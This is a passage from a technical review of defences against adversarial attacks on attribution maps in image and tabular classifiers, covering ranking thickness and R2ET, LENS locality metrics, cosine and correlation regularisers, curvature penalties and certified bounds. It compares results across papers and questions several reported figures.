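Ranking thickness measures how consistently feature i outranks feature j near an input x. It is the fraction of the straight line from x to a nearby input x′ on which i scores at least as high as j, averaged over choices of x′, which can be picked at random or by an attack. A thickness of 1 means that the pair keeps its order along all of these lines. For a whole map, Chen and colleagues average the thickness over all k(d − k) pairs of a top-k feature and a lower-ranked one, ignoring the order within each group.

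A fraction of this kind jumps when a pair flips, so gradient descent can't work with it directly. They therefore replace it with the average gap along the line:

$$\Theta(x,i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\!\left[\int_0^1 h\big(x+t(x'-x),\,i,\,j\big)\,dt\right]$$

The replacement loses some information. If the gap is 1 on nine tenths of the line and −1 on the rest, the average is still 0.8, even though the pair has flipped where the gap is −1.

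Computing Θ for every training image would still be expensive, because it takes many neighbours and many points on each line. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a lower bound that needs only the image itself:

$$\Theta(x,i,j) \;\ge\; h(x,i,j) - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|_2$$

Here ε is the radius of an L_2 input ball, and H_i(x) is the i-th row of the input Hessian, which describes how the score of feature i changes as the input moves. To first order, a step of length ε can reduce the gap by at most ε‖H_i − H_j‖. The reduction grows evenly along the line, so its average is half its final value, which gives the factor of ½.

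Since the bound uses curvature at x alone, it can fail in the same way as the first-order formula for the gradient. For the earlier function f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200x₂), the gradient at x₂ = 0 is (1, 2), so the second feature leads by 1. The Hessian there is zero, so the bound gives an average gap of at least 1 for any ε. But on the line to x₂ = π/200, the second feature leads for only the first third of the way, and the average gap is −1. Replacing the curvature at x with its maximum over the ball makes the bound valid, but requires either searching the ball or accepting a much looser limit. The original inequality is therefore useful for guiding training, but it does not certify the ranking.

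Low curvature isn't enough to keep a feature ranking stable, because two features with nearly equal scores can swap places even where the gradient moves very little. Lowering the curvature may also shrink the gaps between scores. If training divides every gradient by 10, the gaps and the curvature both fall tenfold, and each pair swaps as easily as before.

The natural target would then be the ratio of gap to curvature, which such a rescaling does not change. Chen and colleagues tried a ratio of this kind and found that training could hardly converge. The ratio worked better when they used it to retrain networks that could already classify, for up to ten epochs.

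### Training for the top features

The main training method is called Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness, or R2ET. It rewards the gaps and penalises the curvature as two separate terms:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \;-\; \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k} h(x,i,j)\Big] \;+\; \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|H(x)\|_2\big]$$

Setting λ₁ = 0 leaves only the curvature penalty, and setting λ₂ = 0 leaves only the reward for gaps. Unlike adversarial training, R2ET doesn't need an attack at each update, so it takes much less computation. A variant called R2ET-mm compares only features near the cutoff between the top k and the rest, since features far down the list are unlikely to enter the top k.

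Chen and colleagues tested the trained networks with two attacks. The distance attack maximises the L_2 distance between the original and altered maps, and the ranking attack tries to close the score gaps directly. On ADHD, a dataset of brain networks, an ordinarily trained network kept 81.1% of its top 50 features under the distance attack but only 45.5% under the ranking attack. Testing that network with the distance attack alone would have made its explanations look far more stable than they are. On the Adult and CIFAR-10 datasets, the two attacks were about equally effective against ordinarily trained networks.

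The next table gives the percentage of the top k features that stayed in the top k after the ranking attack. Adult, Bank and COMPAS are tabular datasets of personal data, with k = 8. The other datasets contain images or brain networks, with k = 50.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Softplus | Curvature penalty only | Gap reward only | R2ET | R2ET-mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 87.8 |
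| Bank | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 75.1 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 82.1 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 58.8 |
| BP | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 73.8 |

On the three tables of personal data, the curvature penalty alone did slightly worse than no defence at all, which supports the claim that the penalty isn't sufficient. On MNIST, however, adding the gap reward to the penalty gained just half a percentage point, and on the CIFAR-10 images the penalty alone beat R2ET. The penalty alone also did best on BP, the other set of brain networks, although the model trained with it was noticeably less accurate than the one trained with R2ET-mm.

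R2ET's clearest success was on ADHD, where it kept 71.6% of the top features and no other method in the table exceeded 61%. It failed most clearly on Bank, where it did worse than ordinary training, while the gap reward alone kept every top feature. Chen and colleagues conjecture that with few features, it's easy to preserve the ranking by widening the gaps, and the curvature penalty then hurts by narrowing them. With many features, they suggest, widening the gaps isn't enough and both terms help. This after-the-fact explanation fits most of the table.

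Chen and colleagues have better evidence that thickness is worth measuring. For an R2ET network on COMPAS, the number of steps the attack needed to flip the first pair of features correlated much more strongly with thickness than with the Hessian norm. On every dataset for which they report both measures, the network with the highest thickness also kept the most of its top features, though on some datasets the differences in thickness were tiny. But R2ET maximises only the terms of the approximate bound, not thickness itself, and they give this as the reason it doesn't always perform best.

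A stable ranking is of little use if its top features don't affect the network's predictions. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed features from the top of the ranking until the prediction changed. On MNIST, this took 37% of the features with ordinary training but only 18% with R2ET, so R2ET's top features mattered more to the prediction. On Adult, R2ET raised the share from 24% to 32%. They left Wang and Kong's cosine-based training out of the comparison because of its training time. Their version of adversarial training used a single attack step, which they acknowledge is unstable.

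### When importance moves to the next pixel

Top-k intersection, the measure behind these results, ignores how far importance moves within an image. If a neighboring pixel replaces an important one in the top k, the measure counts a full miss, just as it would if the replacement were in the opposite corner. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that such harmless shifts make attributions look more fragile than they are. They believe this is why random noise can appear as strong as a deliberate attack, as it nearly did in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues.

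Their remedy, which they call LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), accepts near misses. Let S be the top k pixels of the original map and T those of the altered map. Write N_w(S) for all pixels within a square window of side 2w + 1 around any pixel in S. The two basic measures are

$$\text{LENS-precision} = \frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS-recall} = \frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

LENS-precision is the share of original top pixels with an altered top pixel nearby, and LENS-recall is the share of altered top pixels with an original one nearby. When w = 0, both reduce to top-k intersection. For τ and Spearman's correlation, Kamath and colleagues replace each score with the average over its window before computing the correlation.

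They also worry about maps whose top pixels all crowd into one small part of the object, so they choose "diverse" top pixels. They take the highest-scoring pixel, rule out its neighbours within the window, take the highest-scoring pixel that remains, and continue until they have k pixels. They then apply the LENS measures to these pixels instead.

The change in the scores is dramatic. For one flower photograph under the top-k attack, with k = 1,000:

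| Measure | Ordinary top pixels | Diverse top pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intersection | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| LENS-recall, w = 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| LENS-precision, w = 1 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| LENS-recall, w = 2 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| LENS-precision, w = 2 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, average top-100 intersection was near 40%, while LENS-precision with w = 1 was above 90%.

Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the window can never lower the score, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the attack did little. It has to be compared with the score that unrelated maps would get. On MNIST, if the top 100 pixels of the altered map fell at random among the 784 pixels, about 13% of the original top pixels would still be in the top 100, but about 71% would have an altered top pixel within a 3 × 3 window. With 1,000 random pixels in a 224 × 224 image and w = 3, the corresponding figures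 are 2% and 63%. Real top pixels cluster, so these are only rough reference points, but they suggest that a LENS score of 0.7 is much weaker evidence that the attack did little than a top-k intersection of 0.7.

Evidence about what people see would help settle which measure is fairer. Kamath and colleagues showed survey participants flower photographs, each with its original map and a map made after noise or an attack, without telling them which was which. They report that 70.37% of responses agreed with LENS-precision at w = 3 and 29.63% with top-k intersection. But their sorting of the responses favours LENS. They counted a response for top-k intersection only if the participant preferred the original map. If someone found both maps related to the image but noticed that they differed, the response counted for LENS, although noticing a difference is what a low top-k score would predict.

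Still, the choice of measure can reverse a comparison between networks. On ImageNet with random noise, Kamath and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and one with adversarial training:

| Attribution | Training | Top-k intersection | LENS, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ordinary | 0.383 | 0.788 |
| Gradient | adversarial | 0.173 | 0.725 |
| IG | ordinary | 0.264 | 0.715 |
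| IG | adversarial | 0.195 | 0.734 |
| DeepLIFT | ordinary | 0.291 | 0.764 |
| DeepLIFT | adversarial | 0.557 | 0.975 |

Adversarial training made IG less stable when measured by top-k intersection but slightly more stable when measured by LENS. It made the plain gradient less stable by both measures. On the smaller datasets, adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM each beat ordinary training by either measure, so the earlier findings in favour of those defences still hold when locality is taken into account.

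Cosine similarity also ignores the distance between pixels. If a map's only bright pixel moves one place to the right, the map's direction changes by 90 degrees, although a reader would hardly notice the shift. Averaging both maps over 3 × 3 windows before comparing them raises the cosine from 0 to 0.67, because the two blurred spots share six of their nine pixels. This doesn't work for tabular data, because the column next to income is no more similar to income than any other column.

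A high LENS score also depends on which attack was used. The flower, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST scores above come from the top-k attack, which tries to change the exact set of top pixels. Shifting importance by one pixel is enough to do that, so the attack's objective doesn't reward moving it farther. Kamath and colleagues tried to build an attack against LENS-precision itself, but it was weaker than the original attack by both measures. They conclude that attacking these measures may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds such an attack, it's hard to know how much of the stability measured by LENS would survive it.

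## Defences that replace the norm, and how they compare

R2ET trains on the gaps between feature scores. Other alternatives to a norm penalty use the correlation or angle between two attribution maps, the gradient's resemblance to the image, or the curvature of the loss. Most of them still search for altered images inside an L_p input ball, so they drop the norm only as a measure of how much the attribution has changed.

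### Correlation between maps

Ivankay and colleagues penalise a low Pearson correlation between the maps of the original and altered images. Pearson's correlation ρ is the cosine similarity of two maps after subtracting each map's mean from its scores. Their first objective, AAT (adversarial attributional training), is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)}\frac{1-\rho\big(g(x),g(x')\big)}{2}\Big]$$

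where g is IG from a black image. The penalty runs from 0 for perfectly correlated maps to 1 for opposite ones. A second version, AdvAAT, moves the classification loss inside the maximum and evaluates it at x′, so it trains for stable labels as well. In both versions the attack step looks for images that damage the map. Ivankay and colleagues chose correlation as a smooth stand-in for Kendall's τ and top-k intersection, which gradient descent can't optimise directly.

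Wang and Kong object that Pearson's correlation is unstable when all the scores in a map are nearly equal. The correlation subtracts the mean, which then leaves only small differences that a slight change can reverse. The earlier maps (13, 12, 11) and (11, 12, 13) are 8 degrees apart, but their Pearson correlation is −1.

Kendall's τ for these two maps is also −1. A defender who wants to keep τ high would want a large penalty here, but the cosine penalty, 1 − cos α, is only 0.009. Adding a constant to every score changes neither τ nor Pearson's correlation, so the instability that Wang and Kong describe is partly a property of τ itself. However, they report that cosine followed τ more closely than Pearson's correlation did in their simulation with random vectors.

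The choice between cosine similarity and Pearson correlation may hardly matter for typical heat maps. If two maps each divide their credit equally among 1,000 of 50,176 pixels and share 500 of those pixels, their cosine similarity is 0.50 and their Pearson correlation is 0.49. The two measures differ substantially only when the mean score is large compared with the spread of the scores.

### Alignment with the image

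*Attributional Robustness Training using Input-gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2020) trains the gradient to resemble the image. Its triplet loss involves three vectors: the image x, the gradient of the correct class y, and the gradient of the runner-up r, the wrong class with the largest logit. As Ivankay and colleagues restate it, the penalty is

$$\ln\!\Big(1+\exp\big[\cos(\nabla f_r(x'),x)-\cos(\nabla f_y(x'),x)\big]\Big)$$

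The penalty falls as the correct class's gradient aligns more closely with the image and the runner-up's gradient aligns less closely. Training uses the x′ that makes the penalty largest within the ball around the input.

The loss can limit the angle between the gradient maps of x and x′ even though it never compares them directly. If both gradients are within 30 degrees of the image, they are within 60 degrees of each other. If both are 45 degrees or more from the image, this argument no longer rules out a right angle between them.

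Resemblance to the image is also a questionable target. Most of an MNIST image is black, and black pixels have the value zero, so they add nothing to the dot product whatever their gradients. Ivankay and colleagues tried rescaling pixel values to run from −1 to 1, but the scores on the two MNIST datasets barely improved overall. The rescaling rewards negative gradients on dark pixels, which is just as arbitrary. Sarkar and colleagues point out that the method fails when the object is darker than its surroundings or when bright pixels lie outside it, because the loss then pulls the attribution away from the object.

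Sarkar and colleagues keep an L_1 norm but weight it by each pixel's original score. If a pixel's score grows in magnitude without changing sign, they penalise the change multiplied by the score. If the score moves the other way, they penalise the change alone. For a pixel that scores 10, the penalty is therefore 5 for a rise of 0.5 but only 0.5 for a fall of the same size, although losing an important pixel seems worse. For a pixel that scores 0.01, the penalties are 0.005 and 0.5. The balance between the two terms thus depends on the scale of the logits.

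Despite its flaws, alignment does well on natural photographs. Ivankay and colleagues trained all the networks in the next table themselves. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with broader classes. The value of k is 50 for MNIST and 300 for Restricted ImageNet.

| Training | MNIST: attacked accuracy | Top-k | τ | Restricted ImageNet: attacked accuracy | Top-k | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
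| Ordinary | 12.1% | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 92.7% | 0.52 | 0.19 | 68.2% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Alignment | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.40 | 67.7% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| AAT | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.02% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| AdvAAT | 77.1% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 61.1% | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The AAT networks got almost every image wrong under an attack on the label, but kept 76% and 91% of their top pixels under an attack on the map. So a network can have stable attributions without stable predictions, which fits the finding of Ghorbani and colleagues that the two kinds of fragility can lie in unrelated directions. AAT lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly on Restricted ImageNet, from 89.1% to 88.4%, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 89.9% to 73.7%.

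### A penalty on curvature

In their 2020 work on smoothed geometry, Wang and colleagues penalise the largest eigenvalue of an approximate Hessian of the loss:

$$\tilde H = W\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

The columns of W are the gradients of the logits, and p is the vector of class probabilities. The calculation requires neither an attack nor the second derivatives of the logits, and it evaluates everything at the original image.

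In a ReLU network, this approximation equals the true Hessian almost everywhere, because the logits have no curvature between kinks. But it leaves out the kinks, where a logit's gradient changes direction. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇M‖², where p is now the probability of the correct class and M is the margin between the logits. The curvature penalty therefore penalizes the length of the margin's gradient, with a weight that falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. It can steady the gradient's direction only indirectly, through whatever changes to the network shorten its gradients.

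### The cosine regulariser

Wang and Kong's integrated gradients regulariser, IGR, adds the angle to an existing method of adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde x,y;\theta)+\lambda\big(1-\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))\big)\Big]$$

Here x̃ is an altered image, and both maps start from a black baseline. The experiments test three choices of 𝓛: ordinary adversarial training (AT), TRADES and MART. TRADES adds a penalty on the difference between the class probabilities for x and x̃, and MART gives that penalty more weight when the network assigns the correct class a low probability.

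To match the regulariser, x̃ should be the image in the ball that turns the map the most. Wang and Kong write down this search but skip it to save time. They reuse the images that AT and MART create to raise the classification loss, or that TRADES creates to change the class probabilities. With AT, one update goes as follows:

1. Compute IG at the original image x.
2. Start from a random point in the input ball and run PGD to raise the classification loss, which gives x̃.
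3. Compute IG at x̃.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss at x̃ plus λ(1 − cos α), where α is the angle between the two maps.

The shortcut saves a lot of computation. With m points per integral, each update differentiates 2m gradients a second time, which is 100 when m = 50, compared with 450 in the MNIST settings for IG-NORM. However, training measures the angle at an image chosen to attack the label. The penalty may be low at that image even if another image in the ball changes the map much more.

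Wang and Kong also connect the angle to which neurons are active. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, they derive

$$\cos\big(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)\big)\approx\frac{P(A\cap B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}}$$

where A is the event that a unit is active for x, and B the event that it is active for x̃. The hidden units have no biases, so IG is again the image multiplied by the gradient, which here is a weighted sum of the active units' weight vectors. In a high-dimensional space, random weight vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so only the units that both images activate contribute to the dot product. If each image activates 500 units and they have 450 in common, the cosine is about 0.9, or an angle of 26 degrees.

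The derivation relies on severe assumptions. It takes the weights to be random, as they are before training. Every unit is then active with probability ½, and the right-hand side reduces to 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. Training can't change that value without breaking the assumption of random weights. The derivation also requires every pixel in an image to have nearly the same brightness, which rules out MNIST digits.

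The measurements are better evidence for the link. Adding IGR raised the overlap between the active neurons with all three methods on all three datasets. For AT on MNIST, the overlap rose only from 0.40 to 0.43. It rose most for TRADES, where attributions also improved most.

### Wang and Kong's results

Wang and Kong trained a seven-layer network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They ran the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues for 200 steps, five times on each image, and averaged the results. The input budget was 0.3 with k = 100 for the first two datasets, and 8/255 with k = 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

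| Training | MNIST: top-k | τ | Fashion-MNIST: top-k | τ | CIFAR-10: top-k | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 0.096 | 42.8% | 0.188 | 46.7% | 0.166 |
| IG-NORM | 36.1% | 0.156 | 51.8% | 0.345 | 74.5% | 0.581 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 41.5% | 0.224 | 57.3% | 0.410 | 78.7% | 0.690 |
| AdvAAT | 51.7% | 0.379 | 73.6% | 0.581 | 72.1% | 0.548 |
| Alignment | 30.4% | 0.144 | 31.7% | 0.208 | 70.4% | 0.688 |
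| Curvature penalty | 38.8% | 0.165 | 60.4% | 0.432 | 71.2% | 0.550 |
| AT | 34.4% | 0.185 | 32.0% | 0.152 | 72.2% | 0.558 |
| AT + IGR | 33.4% | 0.158 | 53.4% | 0.375 | 73.4% | 0.578 |
| TRADES | 36.4% | 0.213 | 57.0% | 0.258 | 78.3% | 0.690 |
| TRADES + Pearson | 52.0% | 0.432 | 79.2% | 0.579 | 71.3% | 0.524 |
| TRADES + IGR | 56.1% | 0.454 | 80.6% | 0.657 | 80.3% | 0.694 |
| MART | 32.5% | 0.126 | 58.6% | 0.426 | 76.1% | 0.619 |
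| MART + IGR | 37.3% | 0.185 | 58.0% | 0.432 | 76.6% | 0.633 |

TRADES with IGR has the best result in every column. On MNIST, it beats IG-SUM-NORM by nearly 15 points of top-k intersection. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset of colour photographs here, its lead is 1.6 points. IGR adds very little on that dataset, since TRADES without it comes within 2 points of TRADES with it.

The comparison between TRADES with IGR and IG-SUM-NORM also changes two things at once, the base training method and the penalty. IG-SUM-NORM adds an L_1 penalty to ordinary adversarial training, so its natural counterpart is AT with IGR, which adds a cosine penalty instead. IG-SUM-NORM does better than AT with IGR in all six columns. This doesn't show that an L_1 penalty is better than a cosine penalty, because IG-SUM-NORM includes its penalty in the search for altered images and IGR doesn't. AdvAAT, which also searches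 for damage to the map, beats AT with IGR by about 18 points on MNIST and 20 on Fashion-MNIST, though not on CIFAR-10. How each method chooses its training images may matter as much as how it compares maps. A version of IGR with its own search would help separate the two effects, but Wang and Kong don't report one.

They describe their results more favourably than the numbers justify. They write that models with IGR outperform their counterparts on both measures. IGR improves 15 of the 18 figures, but AT with IGR does worse than AT alone on both measures on MNIST, and MART with IGR has slightly lower top-k intersection than MART alone on Fashion-MNIST. They also say that adversarial methods help especially on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but AT did worse than ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST.

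As a side effect, IGR slightly raised accuracy under most attacks on the label. Wang and Kong conclude that it does this without reducing ordinary accuracy, which is true of most of their networks. But for AT on Fashion-MNIST, IGR lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.8% to 81.0% while raising top-k intersection by 21 points.

### Figures that do not match between papers

Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that IG-NORM kept 71.4% of the top 100 pixels on MNIST, about twice the 36.1% in Wang and Kong's re-run. Wang and Kong also used 200 attack steps, so the length of the attack can't explain the gap. The scoring should have favoured the re-run, because Chen and colleagues used the worst of three attacks (by τ) while Wang and Kong averaged five.

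Top-k intersection also fell for other methods, by 14 points for ordinary training, 28 for adversarial training and 31 for IG-SUM-NORM, so a problem confined to IG-NORM can't be the whole explanation. The network is one plausible cause, because Wang and Kong used four convolutional and three fully connected layers, and Chen and colleagues had found that IG-NORM training became very unstable as they added layers. Tuning may also have contributed, because the 71.4% was the best of ten runs with different numbers of integration points, and Wang and Kong don't list the number of points or λ for their re-runs.

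AdvAAT shows a similar gap on MNIST, with 77% in the original work and 51.7% in the re-run. In this case the tests differed, as Ivankay and colleagues attacked for 7 steps and used k = 50. They also copied the IG-SUM-NORM figures in their comparison from the 2019 paper, so they tested their own methods with a much shorter attack than the one used on the method they claimed to beat.

Even with a fixed test, random variation in training can affect results more than the choice of defence. Ivankay and colleagues trained the same MNIST network from different initial weights and attacked its gradient maps. Two adversarially trained versions had almost the same ordinary accuracy (98.9% and 99.1%) and the same accuracy under attack (93.6%), but one kept 40% of its maps' top pixels and the other kept 11%. IG maps may vary less, but Wang and Kong give only one figure for each method, so a lead of 1.6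 points on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for any ranking.

Ivankay and colleagues found that extreme values of the attack's softplus parameter β made the second derivatives vanish, so the attack failed and the network looked more robust than it was.

### A gradient penalty judged by angle

If a norm penalty were the wrong tool for controlling direction, it should do badly in a test that measures only direction. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour ran such a test in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, released in May 2026. They scaled the attribution maps of the original and altered images to length 1 and searched for the altered image that put the two maps farthest apart, with a tiny penalty for changing the output. Their sensitivity score is therefore close to the distance between the scaled maps, 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between them.

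The next table gives their results for the plain gradient on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The angles correspond to the average ResNet-50 scores.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | Sensitivity | Angle | ViT-B/16: accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 36° | 67% | 0.11 |
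| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 6° | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0° | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 6° | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 12° | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 17° | 66% | 0.10 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 6° | 73% | 0.07 |

The gradient-norm penalty adds λ times the squared L_2 length of the gradient of the correct class's log-probability. It does not measure the gradient's direction, and a shorter gradient is easier to turn by a given angle. On ResNet-50, however, it cut the average sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.11 and gave the highest accuracy in the table. The changes in the gradient must have shrunk by a larger factor than the gradient itself, so a norm penalty can stabilise direction in practice.

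The same kind of penalty doesn't always reduce sensitivity. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised sensitivity from 0.35 to about 0.57, or from roughly 20 to 33 degrees. It made little difference to IG on Imagenette, where sensitivity fell only from 0.10 to 0.08, while adversarial training brought it down to 0.04. The plain gradient's average sensitivity of 0.11 has a standard deviation of 0.31. Since the scores can hardly fall below zero, many of them must be very small, while the maps for a minority of images still turn a long way.

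A perfect score can also mean that the network no longer works. Replacing every ReLU with softplus after training brought the sensitivity on ResNet-50 to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. (The softplus remedy of Dombrowski and colleagues leaves the predictions alone, so this collapse doesn't count against it.)

Some of the other scores may also be too low. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain log-probabilities rather than logits, which gives the attack nonzero second derivatives without replacing ReLU with softplus. In a ReLU network, those derivatives come only from the softmax that turns logits into probabilities. They carry no information about nearby kinks, so an attack that follows them could miss the changes that matter most. The attack also runs for only 10 steps.

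### How the learning rate affects the gradient

Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 did about as well as the gradient penalty, which took roughly four times as long to train. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the effect implicit curvature regularisation, because the training objective contains no extra term.

The first concerns the loss as a function of the weights. Suppose there is a single weight w, and the loss near a minimum is cw²/2, where c is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηc)w, which shrinks only if c is below 2/η. At a sharper minimum, training overshoots and leaves. The limit on c is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 for a rate of 0.5, so a large learning rate lets training settle only where the loss is fairly flat in the weights.

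The second step carries flatness over to the inputs. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix, so a small change in the weights can reproduce the effect of any small change in the input. If the output barely responds to the weights, it can't respond strongly to the input either, unless the weights are very large. For a squared-error loss this gives

$$\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\;\lesssim\;\frac{2}{\eta\,c(x)}$$

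where G_x is the part of the input Hessian that comes from the logits' gradients, and c(x) depends on the sizes of the weights and the layers' activations. G_x is built from products of those gradients, so this bound, too, limits the length of gradients rather than their angle.

The argument assumes that training has nearly converged and that c(x) doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the second assumption on a three-layer MNIST network. Lowering an upper limit on curvature also doesn't guarantee that the actual curvature falls, and they present the result as a trend in expectation.

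The experiment probably overstates what most people would gain from a large learning rate. Its baseline rate was set low so that every competing method would train, whereas Wang and Kong started their ResNet-18 at 0.1. Someone who already uses a conventional rate may already have part of the benefit. A single large rate made training unstable for the vision transformer, so the experiment used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for its final classifier.

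### Attention maps

Vision transformers offer another kind of attribution, often shown as a heat map, based on the attention weights that determine how much each image patch draws on every other patch. The improvements for gradients often don't carry over to these maps. On Imagenette, Mehrpanah and colleagues tested attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers. Its sensitivity rose from 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.30 with the gradient penalty and 0.35 with the larger learning rate. The sensitivity of the average attention over all layers rose from 0.03 to 0.12 and 0.11, respectively. Adversarial training slightly lowered the sensitivity of both measures.

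Mehrpanah and colleagues trace this to the softmax, which makes the attention weights for each patch add up to 1. If the weights must stay spread out almost evenly, no input change can move them far. Entropy measures this spread, and they argue that a higher minimum entropy means a less sensitive map, though their proof shows only that the upper limit on sensitivity falls. Large learning rates produce more concentrated attention, which leaves more room for change. The stable maps of the ordinarily trained network had an average entropy of 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, so they were stable largely because they barely distinguished one patch from another.

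Replacing the softmax with an unnormalised alternative let the larger learning rate reduce sensitivity again in some cases. The sensitivity of rollout fell from 0.29 to 0.17 and that of the final layer's raw attention from 0.47 to 0.33, but that of a method combining attention with gradients rose from 0.73 to 1.01. These reductions appeared with only one of the activation functions tested, GELU. The softmax does not always prevent such reductions. With a small transformer on CIFAR-10 and the softmax still in place, the larger learning rate reduced the sensitivity of average attention from 0.59 to 0.34, although rollout became slightly less stable.

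## What certified bounds guarantee inside a norm ball

An attack may miss the altered image that changes the map most, so it gives only a lower limit on the worst case. If the most damaging image an attack finds turns the map by 20 degrees, the true maximum is at least 20 degrees but could be 90. A certificate gives an upper limit by proving that no input in the ball can change the map by more than a stated amount. That limit may be much higher than the true maximum, so failing to certify a map doesn't show that anyone can attack it.

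### Upper bounds from a locally linear map

In *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, Wang and Kong calculate the largest attribution distance that an input change can cause. They assume that the attribution changes linearly with the input inside the ball. For a given input change, the attribution change then depends only on H = ∇g(x), the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every feature. For the plain gradient, H is the input Hessian. As in the attacks, softplus replaces ReLU so that these derivatives aren't zero.

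For an L_2 ball of radius ε, the bound extends the earlier eigenvalue limit for the plain gradient to other attributions:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le \xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon$$

where ξ_max is the largest singular value of H, the greatest factor by which H can stretch a vector. If the attribution really is linear in the ball, an attacker can reach this bound exactly by moving the input in the direction that H stretches most.

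An L_∞ budget makes the problem harder. The attacker can move each pixel value by up to ε in either direction, and finding the best combination is NP-hard, so Wang and Kong settle for looser bounds. The simplest uses the fact that the L_∞ ball fits inside an L_2 ball of radius √d ε, which gives √d ξ_max ε. A second bound uses the matrix P = HHᵀ. The squared change in the map is the sum of P_ij δ_i δ_j over all pairs of features, and no term in that sum can exceed ε²|P_ij|. So

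$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}|P_{ij}|}$$

For IG on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES and IGR, the second bound averages 0.52 at ε = 0.1, while the simpler one would be about 9.4. Wang and Kong argue that the second bound is tighter because P is nearly diagonal. When P has large off-diagonal entries, the simpler bound can be lower. Both are valid under the same assumption, so one can always use the smaller.

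These calculations ignore the requirement that the predicted class stay the same. The bounds remain valid because dropping a restriction on the attacker cannot lower the maximum. Wang and Kong also show that enforcing the requirement wouldn't tighten the bounds much, because in the linear approximation δ and −δ change the map by the same amount, and at least one of them keeps the original class ahead of the runner-up.

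A bound of 9.4 would probably exceed the length of most of these CIFAR-10 maps, in which case the arcsine relation does not limit the angle.

### What ten million attacks tested

Wang and Kong compared the bounds with more than 10 million attacked images. They used networks trained with six methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and attacked each image 20 times. The next table gives the L_∞ results for IG, with ε = 0.05 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The attack is Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack, and the angles are averages over images.

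| Training | MNIST: τ | Angle under attack | Bound | CIFAR-10: τ | Angle under attack | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.185 | 15° | 39° | 0.558 | 27° | 45° |
| IG-NORM | 0.156 | 16° | 32° | 0.581 | 22° | 35° |
| Alignment | 0.144 | 13° | 64° | 0.688 | 31° | 36° |
| AdvAAT | 0.379 | 11° | 26° | 0.548 | 29° | 39° |
| TRADES | 0.213 | 16° | 33° | 0.690 | 23° | 36° |
| TRADES + IGR | 0.454 | 18° | 27° | 0.694 | 23° | 35° |

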